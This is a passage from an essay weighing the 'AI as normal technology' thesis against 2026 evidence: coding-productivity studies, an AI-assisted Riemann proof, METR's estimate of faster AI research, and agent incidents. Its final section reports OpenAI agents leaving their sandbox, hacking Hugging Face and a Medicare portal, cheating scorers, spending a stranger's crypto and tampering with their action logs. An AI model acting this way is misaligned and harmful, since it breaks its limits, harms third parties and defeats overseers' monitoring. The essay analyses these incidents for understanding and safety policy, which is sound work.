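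In May 2026 they replied to Thompson, who thought the dangers justified "extraordinary" measures, including limits on what companies may release. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. By this standard they consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild, and they think it could help by giving defenders time to prepare.

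The same reply concedes that slow adoption by organisations may protect jobs but doesn't protect anyone from attack, because attackers don't have to go through that process. If anything, slow adoption makes defence harder. The essay had argued that AI favours defenders because they can find and fix flaws in their own systems first. Anthropic gave defenders that head start with Claude Mythos Preview, but maintainers couldn't keep up with the patching. The theory explains this well, since patching depends on people and institutions, but the explanation isn't reassuring.

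Kapoor and Narayanan would say that the maintainers need money and staff, which a policy of resilience should provide. They acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to pay, and in the United States they blame a rigid federal government. They warn that if policymakers don't invest in resilience soon, governments may have to fall back on more burdensome and less effective restrictions.

### Whether "normal" is the wrong word

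Narayanan seems to allow for AI that could eventually run a whole company without human help, though he and Kapoor expect the path there to be gradual. Many readers, however, take the label "normal technology" to mean that AI will never be very capable. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant writes that the label suggests smartphones, autocorrect and YouTube recommendations.

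*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the deeper objection that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has, and could do so slowly. Its author thinks Kapoor and Narayanan are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but that this isn't the important question. Kapoor and Narayanan can answer that they never ruled out such a change, but then "normal" describes only how fast it happens and how to manage it.

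Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of the point in their September 2025 guide, writing that in an ideal world they would have called the essay "AI as Technology". Interest in the essay rose after the disappointing release of GPT-5, but they think one weak product is no evidence for their theory, which predicts slow effects even if the models improve rapidly. People who cite the essay to show that AI is mostly hype have misread it.

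A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal that recommends legal scholarship, is happier with the label and predicts that it will lead to "constructive misinterpretation". The reviewer adds that the essay's argument does not cover laws on present harms such as deepfakes and job displacement. This matters for the broader claim that society should treat AI as a normal product, because someone can agree with Kapoor and Narayanan that AI will affect the economy slowly and still want strict rules for chatbots.

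### How the position had changed by November 2026

In May 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They found that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code. But they acknowledged mounting evidence of agents working alone on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

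On 10 November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and described advanced AI as a "transformative general-purpose technology". They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that the speed of AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change.

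The title refers to a chart of whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing the technology down because they assume nothing else could contain it. People on the opposite side see the obstacles clearly and want to preserve them, for instance by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves among those who take both seriously. For example, if clinical trials delay a new drug, they want to know how to make the trials faster without making them less safe.

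Calling AI transformative is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", which used the same word for electricity and the internet. Their treatment of recursive self-improvement has changed more significantly. The 2025 essay barely mentioned it, and it is now the first item on their research agenda. They want to measure how close it is so that there is early warning of its effects, but they don't say that it would remove the obstacles.

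Their main reason for doubt is what they call a growing chasm between two kinds of task. AI has improved rapidly on tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, and much less on open-ended work where success is a matter of judgement. In their first tests, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote. This is useful evidence about whether AI can do a researcher's whole job, but weaker evidence about the speed of AI research, because much of that work has checkable results. For example, an agent that reduces the cost of training has advanced the field even if it can't write a decent paper about it.

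### Predictions to check, and when

Kapoor and Narayanan say they have tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. The table lists the most useful ones, with a comparison between 2025 and 2027 from their guide.

| Prediction | Evidence against it | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI will not do much better than trained teams at forecasting events such as elections | A clear AI lead over many forecasts | No date, but every election is a test |
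| AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests | A clear AI lead in experiments where agreeing has a real cost | No date |
| The world in 2027 will look much as it did in 2025 | Sudden, widespread changes in work or government | End of 2027 |
| AI will spread slowly where errors are dangerous | Rapid adoption in fields such as medicine or criminal justice | Over decades, though surveys could show a surge at any time |
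| Supervising and instructing AI will make up a growing share of human work | Firms removing the supervisors without losing money | Over decades |

According to the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan would significantly change his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026, a period that ends this month. Companies now sell assistants that can browse, shop and send email. Whether they meet his condition depends on how many different tasks they can handle and how often they fail, but he doesn't seem to have set a threshold for either.

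The persuasion test has a similar problem. Kapoor and Narayanan don't accept as evidence experiments in which people merely change their opinion, or give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often do such things voluntarily. This is a reasonable objection, but it means an AI could outperform professional fundraisers without clearly refuting Kapoor and Narayanan. A better experiment would be hard to run ethically, because it would involve persuading people to harm themselves. The two also admit that they haven't worked out how much to allow for ordinary human weaknesses such as impatience.

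Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on what 2026 would look like gives some support to Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that social effects are harder to predict than technical ones. They call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and that Kokotajlo has conceded this. However, effects that are hard to predict aren't necessarily slow, and the difficulty of predicting them should also make us less confident in forecasts of a gradual transition.

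Most of these tests concern the economy. Kapoor and Narayanan write that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one without the other. The safety argument is much harder to check by waiting. Someone who fears a sudden loss of control also expects ordinary years beforehand, so an uneventful 2027 would support the forecast of slow change but would not show that people could control a far more capable system. Evidence on that has to come from how well the controls work on the agents companies already use.

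## Measurements of what AI products do

Engineers who want people to treat AI as a normal product usually care more about whether it works than about how it will change the economy. They would judge it like any other component, by how often it fails in use and how serious each failure is. By that standard, AI coding tools have so far given software companies a lot more code and somewhat more finished software. But AI also differs from most products with stated uses and tested limits. In November 2026 a language model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and outside examiners estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

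### The engineers' case

The technology writer Anil Dash (2025) says in *The Majority AI View* that most engineers and product managers believe large language models are useful, but that companies have overhyped them, forced them on people and ignored valid criticism. He wants everyone to treat AI as a normal technology, a phrase he takes from Narayanan and Kapoor.

Dash writes that "virtually 100%" of the technology experts he talks to feel this way. This figure comes from his own conversations, not a survey, and people tend to talk to those who agree with them. He adds that many workers hide this opinion because they fear for their careers. If so, their public statements are a poor guide to what they think, and we would need an anonymous survey to learn how common the opinion is.

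Newport writes in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* that he surveyed more than 300 software developers last winter, and that most had moved from writing their own code to instructing agents. Heavy use like this wouldn't disprove the claim that AI companies oversell their products, since someone can use a tool all day and still think it is oversold.

Charity Majors, a co-founder of the software company Honeycomb with a background in system reliability, made a more technical case in 2026 in *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less* on charity.wtf. She thinks that since November 2025 AI has written code about as well as the median engineer, at least for common tasks, and far more cheaply. In her view, knowledge of what the software must do and whether it does it is now scarce. She argues that because a language model can answer the same request differently each time, teams need more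 testing than before, including tests on the live system customers use.

Majors admits that the enthusiasts were right about how quickly AI would learn to write decent code, and that sceptics like her were slow to accept it. The engineers' case is therefore about how to build with the models and doesn't depend on a low opinion of them.

Software has been unusual in having parts that do exactly the same thing every time. Willison (2025) quotes an engineer, writing as potatolicious, who points out that most other fields have always built with unreliable parts. For example, workers on a production line sometimes make mistakes, and process engineers design the line to catch them.

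The comparison is good, but a process engineer can measure how often workers make a particular mistake and expect roughly the same rate next month. A language model's error rate can change with the task, the wording of the request and each new version. How a model handles questions it can't answer correctly also matters. Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 20, one model responds "I don't know" 18 times and gives two wrong answers, while the other gives 20 wrong answers. About 2% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with 20% of the second's. An engineer can send the first model's 18 unanswered questions to a person, but has no easy way to find the second model's 20 wrong answers.

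### How small error rates add up

Agents make this problem worse because they carry out many steps in a row. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *pⁿ*. With twenty steps, that chance is 82% if each step succeeds 99% of the time, but only 36% if each succeeds 95% of the time.

Checking the work changes these figures a lot. The table shows the chance that all 20 steps succeed if a check catches some of the failed steps and the agent retries each of those once, with the same chance of success. It assumes that the check never rejects good work.

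| Share of failed steps that the check catches | 99% success per step | 95% success per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 36% |
| Half | 90% | 59% |
| 90% | 98% | 86% |
| All | 99.8% | 95% |

An agent that fails one step in 20 but has a good check on its work does better than one that fails one step in 100 with no check. A team may therefore gain more from better tests than from a better model.

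The second try may not help, because a model that has misread an instruction will often misread it again. Even then, checking is useful if the agent stops whenever a check catches a failure. With 95% success per step and a check that catches 90% of failures, the agent will finish correctly 36% of the time, stop at a known error 60% of the time, and finish with an unnoticed error 4% of the time. Without a check, it would finish with an unnoticed error 64% of the time, which is far worse for a task such as paying suppliers.

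Real failures are also rarely independent. In 100 tasks of 20 steps each, a 5% failure rate means about 100 failed steps. These would spoil about 64 tasks if they were scattered at random, but only ten if they were concentrated ten to a task because some tasks were much harder than others. Multiplying per-step success rates is a good warning against judging an agent by a single step, but a company has to test an agent on whole jobs to learn how often it finishes them.

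### Twice as much code at one company

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company would measure output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who used AI and when.

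The company reached its target after ten months. The average rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To find out how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting it with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. They estimated that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. The gain was only about 12% at first and grew with use.

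The remaining increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026. Better models or something else at the company may have caused it, so He and colleagues estimate AI's effect on the company at between about 1.5 and 2.09 times. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Two other methods gave average effects of adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual threshold, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

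Developers apparently did not split their work into smaller pieces to raise their pull request counts, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But longer changes are not necessarily more valuable, and the study did not measure sales or profit. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, so the company needed some real benefit to come out ahead.

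The company was also unusually favourable to AI, because it put no limit on spending and had many new projects. Adoption raised output by 44% in code begun since 2022 but by only 12% in older code, and the 12% could be due to chance. He and his colleagues therefore regard their estimates as an upper bound, not an industry average.

The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

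*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably because they direct many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

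Majors might not mind, since she thinks people are bad at checking code, because they get bored and miss small details, and that machines should do it. The company's record is consistent with her view so far, since the share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise. That counts against a sudden drop in quality, but it would not reveal defects nobody has found or code that will be hard to maintain.

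A senior engineer in Silicon Valley told Newport that features he had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had crashed his employer's product twice, and that his boss would fire him if it happened again. He blamed bugs that are hard to spot in code he hadn't written, and a hurried workplace where it was easy to skip the review. He has gone back to writing most of his code by hand.

One engineer's story can show how such a failure happens but not how often. Readers who replied to Newport were divided. One has built several products with AI this year and says they run fine, but most are new projects, the kind for which He and colleagues also found the largest gains. Another spent days reviewing Claude's fix for a bug, and it passed colleagues' strict review, but a week later he or she could barely explain it to a manager. Automated tests can catch a bad fix, but an engineer would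 still need to understand the code when something else breaks.

### From more code to more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the extra code closer to the point where it reaches customers. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, because by 2025 a developer who showed no sign of using AI might have been using it privately.

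The researchers estimated the effects of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| What the researchers counted | Amount compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
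| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Sceptics can cite the 30% increase in releases, which makes AI look less revolutionary than the increase in lines of code does. Releases are closer to what customers get, but they can differ greatly in size, and the figure covers only a minority of the sample because most developers rarely make one. Releases rose by 29% among users of Claude Code but hardly at all among users of OpenAI's Codex, and the study could not determine whether the tools or their users accounted for the difference.

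People may adopt a new tool just before a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a 23% rise. Agents that work alongside developers raised commits by 109%, which is too much for the timing of adoption to explain.

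The researchers say the gains shrink because people still do the later stages. Suppose a release takes ten days, with four spent writing the code and six spent reviewing it, testing it and deciding what users need. If AI makes the writing five times as fast, the release takes 6.8 days, and the team can make 47% more releases. Even if the writing took no time, the release would still take six days, so faster coding alone could not increase the number of releases by more than 67%.

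Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, more code would be useless without more human work to match it, and at 0.25 it would be only slightly more useful. But the estimate reflects how teams worked with the tools of 2022 to 2025. AI can take over later stages too, as it did with much of the reviewing at the company He and colleagues studied.

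Customers have responded more slowly than developers. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has grown in most of the four app marketplaces the researchers examined, and sharply in Apple's. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps had almost no users. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or good ones may take time to find users. The data exclude software that companies build for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit.

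In a 2026 survey, over 70% of software developers said they used AI daily, so reluctance to adopt it is not a good explanation for the industry's modest results. The work surrounding the tool limits the gains, much as the theory of slow diffusion predicts.

The two studies disagree about what makes the gains grow. Among early users of Claude Code, Demirer and colleagues found that the effect jumped when Anthropic released a better model in November 2025. The study by He and colleagues found that gains grew with each developer's accumulated use, and that AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after new models appeared. The comparison with non-users was weak, because only 36 developers were working without AI after the last of those releases. The next few releases could raise output quickly if better models drive the gains, but companies will have to wait for their staff to learn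 if the gains come from practice.

### A proof that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from a standard estimate. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

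In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein describes checking the proof on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files passed Lean's own checker, and a second checker, written independently by other programmers, also found no errors. The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). By 26 November, Rubinstein had also checked a version of the proof that was about 76,000 lines long.

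MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge directed the work, which began with an easier case, then moved to one where combining two ideas seemed possible. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The pace of progress is as striking as the result. In August Anthropic had reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis, though the attempt produced a lesser new result. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries the same million-dollar prize, as the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported the next day. Majors wrote earlier in the year that progress in AI models seemed to have levelled out, though she warned that she might be very wrong. Her view is hard to maintain after these results.

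These results also make it harder to defend describing AI as a normal product, because the maker of a normal product is supposed to know its limits. The limit Anthropic reported in August was out of date by November, and a customer who buys a model to fix software also gets one that can contribute to research mathematics.

It may seem odd that a technology can do this and raise software releases by only 30%. The main reason is that a mathematician can let the model fail as often as necessary. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving some theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. In 300 attempts, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If Lean checks every attempt, it picks out the correct proof and the failures cost only computing time. Without such a check, somebody would have to find about three good proofs among 297 bad ones. (Attempts on a famous problem are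 not really independent, and no amount of checking supplies a missing idea, so this explains only part of Claude's success.)

A proof also has to succeed only once, whereas a product has to work every time someone uses it. Majors writes, "People do not want financial transactions that complete most of the time." Nobody can fully specify what a bank's customers want in a form that a computer can check, so the bank has to test the software and ask people, which takes time even if AI wrote the code in an hour.

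Understanding can lag behind in mathematics too. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof for human readers, with the help of three AI systems. The second version was 265 pages long and still relied on the Lean code for essential steps. Mathematicians can accept the theorem now and take months to learn why it is true, but an engineer responsible for a payment system can't as easily put off understanding how the system works.

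### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much Anthropic's models have accelerated the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made this estimate. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. That score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

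Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Even a figure of 1.3 would mean that progress has sped up, with one year bringing as much improvement as about 16 months did before. At 3, one year would bring as much improvement as three years did.

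METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the central estimate, progress without the extra help from AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR cited no decisive evidence for the cause. Anthropic could also have hired more people or bought more chips.

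METR took no payment from Anthropic, so it is a more credible source than a company preparing to sell shares. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, and secrecy might even be better for safety here. Still, outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

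In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He notes that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Simple extrapolation may be badly wrong, because the outcome depends on whether AI's help grows faster than the research gets harder. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If every generation requires the same amount of work, the next ones take six months, three months and six weeks, and in theory infinitely many would fit into two years. If each generation requires twice as much work as the last, every one still takes 12 months. Finding once that research speed has doubled doesn't show which case applies.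 Measuring both research speed and the work each improvement takes every few months would help to distinguish them.

Today's models can speed up research without being dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, though it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. This finding is more awkward for anyone who wants to treat AI as a normal product, because a regulator can't hold a maker to tested limits if the tests no longer find them.

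### Newport's doubts about superintelligence

Newport has argued since before these results that language models will not lead to superintelligence. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, from autumn 2025, he asked readers to imagine a lecture to bioethicists on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would first want to know why the speaker thought anyone was close to cloning one. He wrote that we had "no idea" how to make AI powerful enough to build cutting-edge computer systems on its own, and that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demos.

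One reader, a safety researcher who also doubts that language models will become superintelligent, accepted the analogy but drew the opposite conclusion. The researcher argued that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and the sceptics among them thought it would take 15 years rather than five, people certainly should discuss fences.

The remark about basic demos is out of date. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied. In September Newport still called recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" futurists had relied on since the 1960s, and said superintelligence was "many, many key technical innovations away". METR's assessment is good evidence against dismissing self-improvement as rhetoric, because AI has probably already sped up research at one leading company.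 It remains unclear whether that process can continue without people, and how far it can go.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that a system built around a language model can contribute an important new idea to a problem that experts had failed to solve for 167 years. This is much more than many sceptics expected of a program that predicts text, but it is not superintelligence. Proving one theorem, even with very little human help, doesn't show that a model can judge which business to start or persuade a hostile government.

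Newport argues more convincingly that almost every breakthrough since the summer of 2025 has been in code or mathematics. Both have highly structured languages and enormous amounts of specialised training data. The November results fit this pattern, since the Riemann hypothesis is mathematics and METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. It would be a mistake to assume that other kinds of work will improve at the same rate.

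However, AI research consists largely of code and mathematics, so a system that was mediocre at everything else might still speed it up. Newport points out that language models are only one kind of AI, and that some of the most impressive systems have little to do with them. If he is right that superintelligence needs a different design, language models could help researchers find it. To rule that out, he would have to show that faster programming, experiments and proofs can't help them discover that design.

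People who expect superintelligence soon have to explain how progress on checkable problems will produce good judgement where nobody can check the answer. Newport's view will look much stronger if the index keeps rising at twice its old rate for another two years while agents still write poor research papers and need people to choose their projects, and much weaker if AI designs a new kind of model that is clearly better at such open-ended work.

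## What the agent incidents of 2026 show

In June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing broke into an Australian government data portal and the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to do either. Newport calls the Hugging Face tests negligent, while OpenAI describes the attack as a "warning shot" about what highly capable agents can now do. The evidence supports both descriptions. OpenAI did not take precautions that would probably have limited the attack, and the agents behaved in ways that would be far more dangerous in a more capable system.

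### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, some of which may have no solution. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards in its products. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

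Both restrictions had already failed during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the agents' first unauthorised message to 12 May. An OpenAI team noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July didn't know how significant these violations were. They repaired the system and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again, and on 11 July they began running code on Hugging Face's servers.

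METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July at OpenAI's request. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI (2026) first said, on 21 July, that the models were trying to steal the test's answers. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents could already produce answers by cheating. The agents spent most of their effort making those answers look legitimate, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had misjudged the scorer, because OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had found its answer. The attack did not improve their scores.

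The agents reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists five customer datasets and one database among what they reached. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also used four accounts on other services and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

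Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were the attackers only after an internal alert on 19 July, and it said so publicly on 21 July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reported that the FBI already knew of the attack when OpenAI made this discovery. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

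### The breach of the Medicare portal

On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face attack. The Australian government did not yet know that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its systems five weeks earlier.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. (The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later gave the date as 18 July, but Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare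 Portal*, also puts the breach in June.)

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and test runs. It did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

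Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the government closed the portal, moved the data to more secure systems and said that the agent had seen no personal information. An inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had failed to notice the breach. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the data "not particularly sensitive" but was concerned that the agent had got past a barrier without anyone asking it to.

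Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may also have been affected. The government plans to introduce a law on AI safety in 2027.

### Other published cases

In September, OpenAI began publishing incidents under a new disclosure framework, starting with six (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). By 16 October the list had grown to 19 (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). Most of the incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later.

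In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. In another, an agent made a payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. Both agents raised ethical doubts about their actions in their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before acting, and then went ahead. The agent that used the wallet reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

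The table shows how long OpenAI took to recognise three of these incidents.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI recognised it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September |
| Cryptocurrency payment | 26 June | September | Mid-October |
| Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |

Other companies have had similar trouble. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping the task and some deception. Anthropic reported 21 of them in the system cards for its own models. The Decoder reported that, according to METR, some of Anthropic's agents also escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks. One reader who replied to Newport mentioned escapes by models from Meta and by the Chinese model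 Kimi K3, but gave no details.

### The case for negligence

Newport compares the Hugging Face tests to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one avoids crashing for long enough to win a navigation contest. He thinks OpenAI took an ordinary technology and made it dangerous. According to Newport, the trouble came from unsupervised hacking agents, which he wants companies to stop extending, running on a language model with its guardrails removed. Ordinary coding agents, by contrast, have long lists of commands they won't run, whatever the model outputs.

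OpenAI's findings support much of this. Before July, it monitored the chain of thought in many of its largest training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the attack. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when it ran them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

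Newport's description of the test environment as "poorly fenced" is a little unfair, because OpenAI had tested the barriers and the agents got through them using flaws nobody knew about. But OpenAI knew in May that agents had reached the internet, and it could have waited to resume the tests until it understood how and why. Its failure to wait is the best evidence of negligence in the ordinary sense, though not necessarily the legal one.

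Newport argues that the danger is confined to this unusual design, citing a recent OpenAI scan of "tens of millions" of coding-agent records that found no high-severity incidents. That is encouraging, but it can't show that the risk is zero. If OpenAI scanned 30 million records and one record in 10 million contained a serious incident, the scan would still find none about 5% of the time. At that rate, 100 million further sessions would produce about ten serious incidents. The true rate could be higher still if the scan missed some cases or if the records weren't typical of how customers use agents.

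The result also depends on what OpenAI counts as high severity, which Newport does not explain. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an incident-database entry written with the help of an AI system, reports that a released OpenAI model deleted customers' files and entire working databases without permission in July. Newport accepts that coding agents make mistakes and argues only that nobody fears they will go rogue in an alarming way. That distinction may matter little to a business that has lost its database. The scan therefore supports his claim that ordinary coding agents rarely do anything like the Hugging Face attack, but not his broader claim that millions of developers use them with "minimal issues".

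The Medicare breach is a bigger problem for Newport's argument. The agent responsible was researching medical spending, and the agent that downloaded the hospital data was also doing research. Neither had been given a hacking test. Newport is still right that checks were missing, since the Medicare agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. But a company that followed his advice and gave up agents built for hacking could still have a research agent that breaks into a government website.

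### The case for early warning

People who see the incidents as a warning emphasise that the agents did harmful things nobody wanted, and that more capable agents could do worse. OpenAI itself makes this argument, and it expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon.

The agents' behaviour partly matches the old worry about badly stated goals. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks OpenAI's automatic graders had probably rewarded successful cheating in earlier training, which made more cheating likely. OpenAI found that complex attempts to cheat became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, and that training had reinforced them. Some agents then stopped working on their own tasks and looked for credentials and access that might help the group. This is a modest but real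 example of a system gathering resources because they help with almost any goal. Unlike in the staged tests of self-preservation, nobody had designed the situation to produce this behaviour.

The attempts at concealment are also worrying. None of the agents in METR's catalogue took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But in July, OpenAI's agents ran a large project to tamper with the records of their own actions. They were trying to fool a scoring program, but incident investigators rely on the same kind of record.

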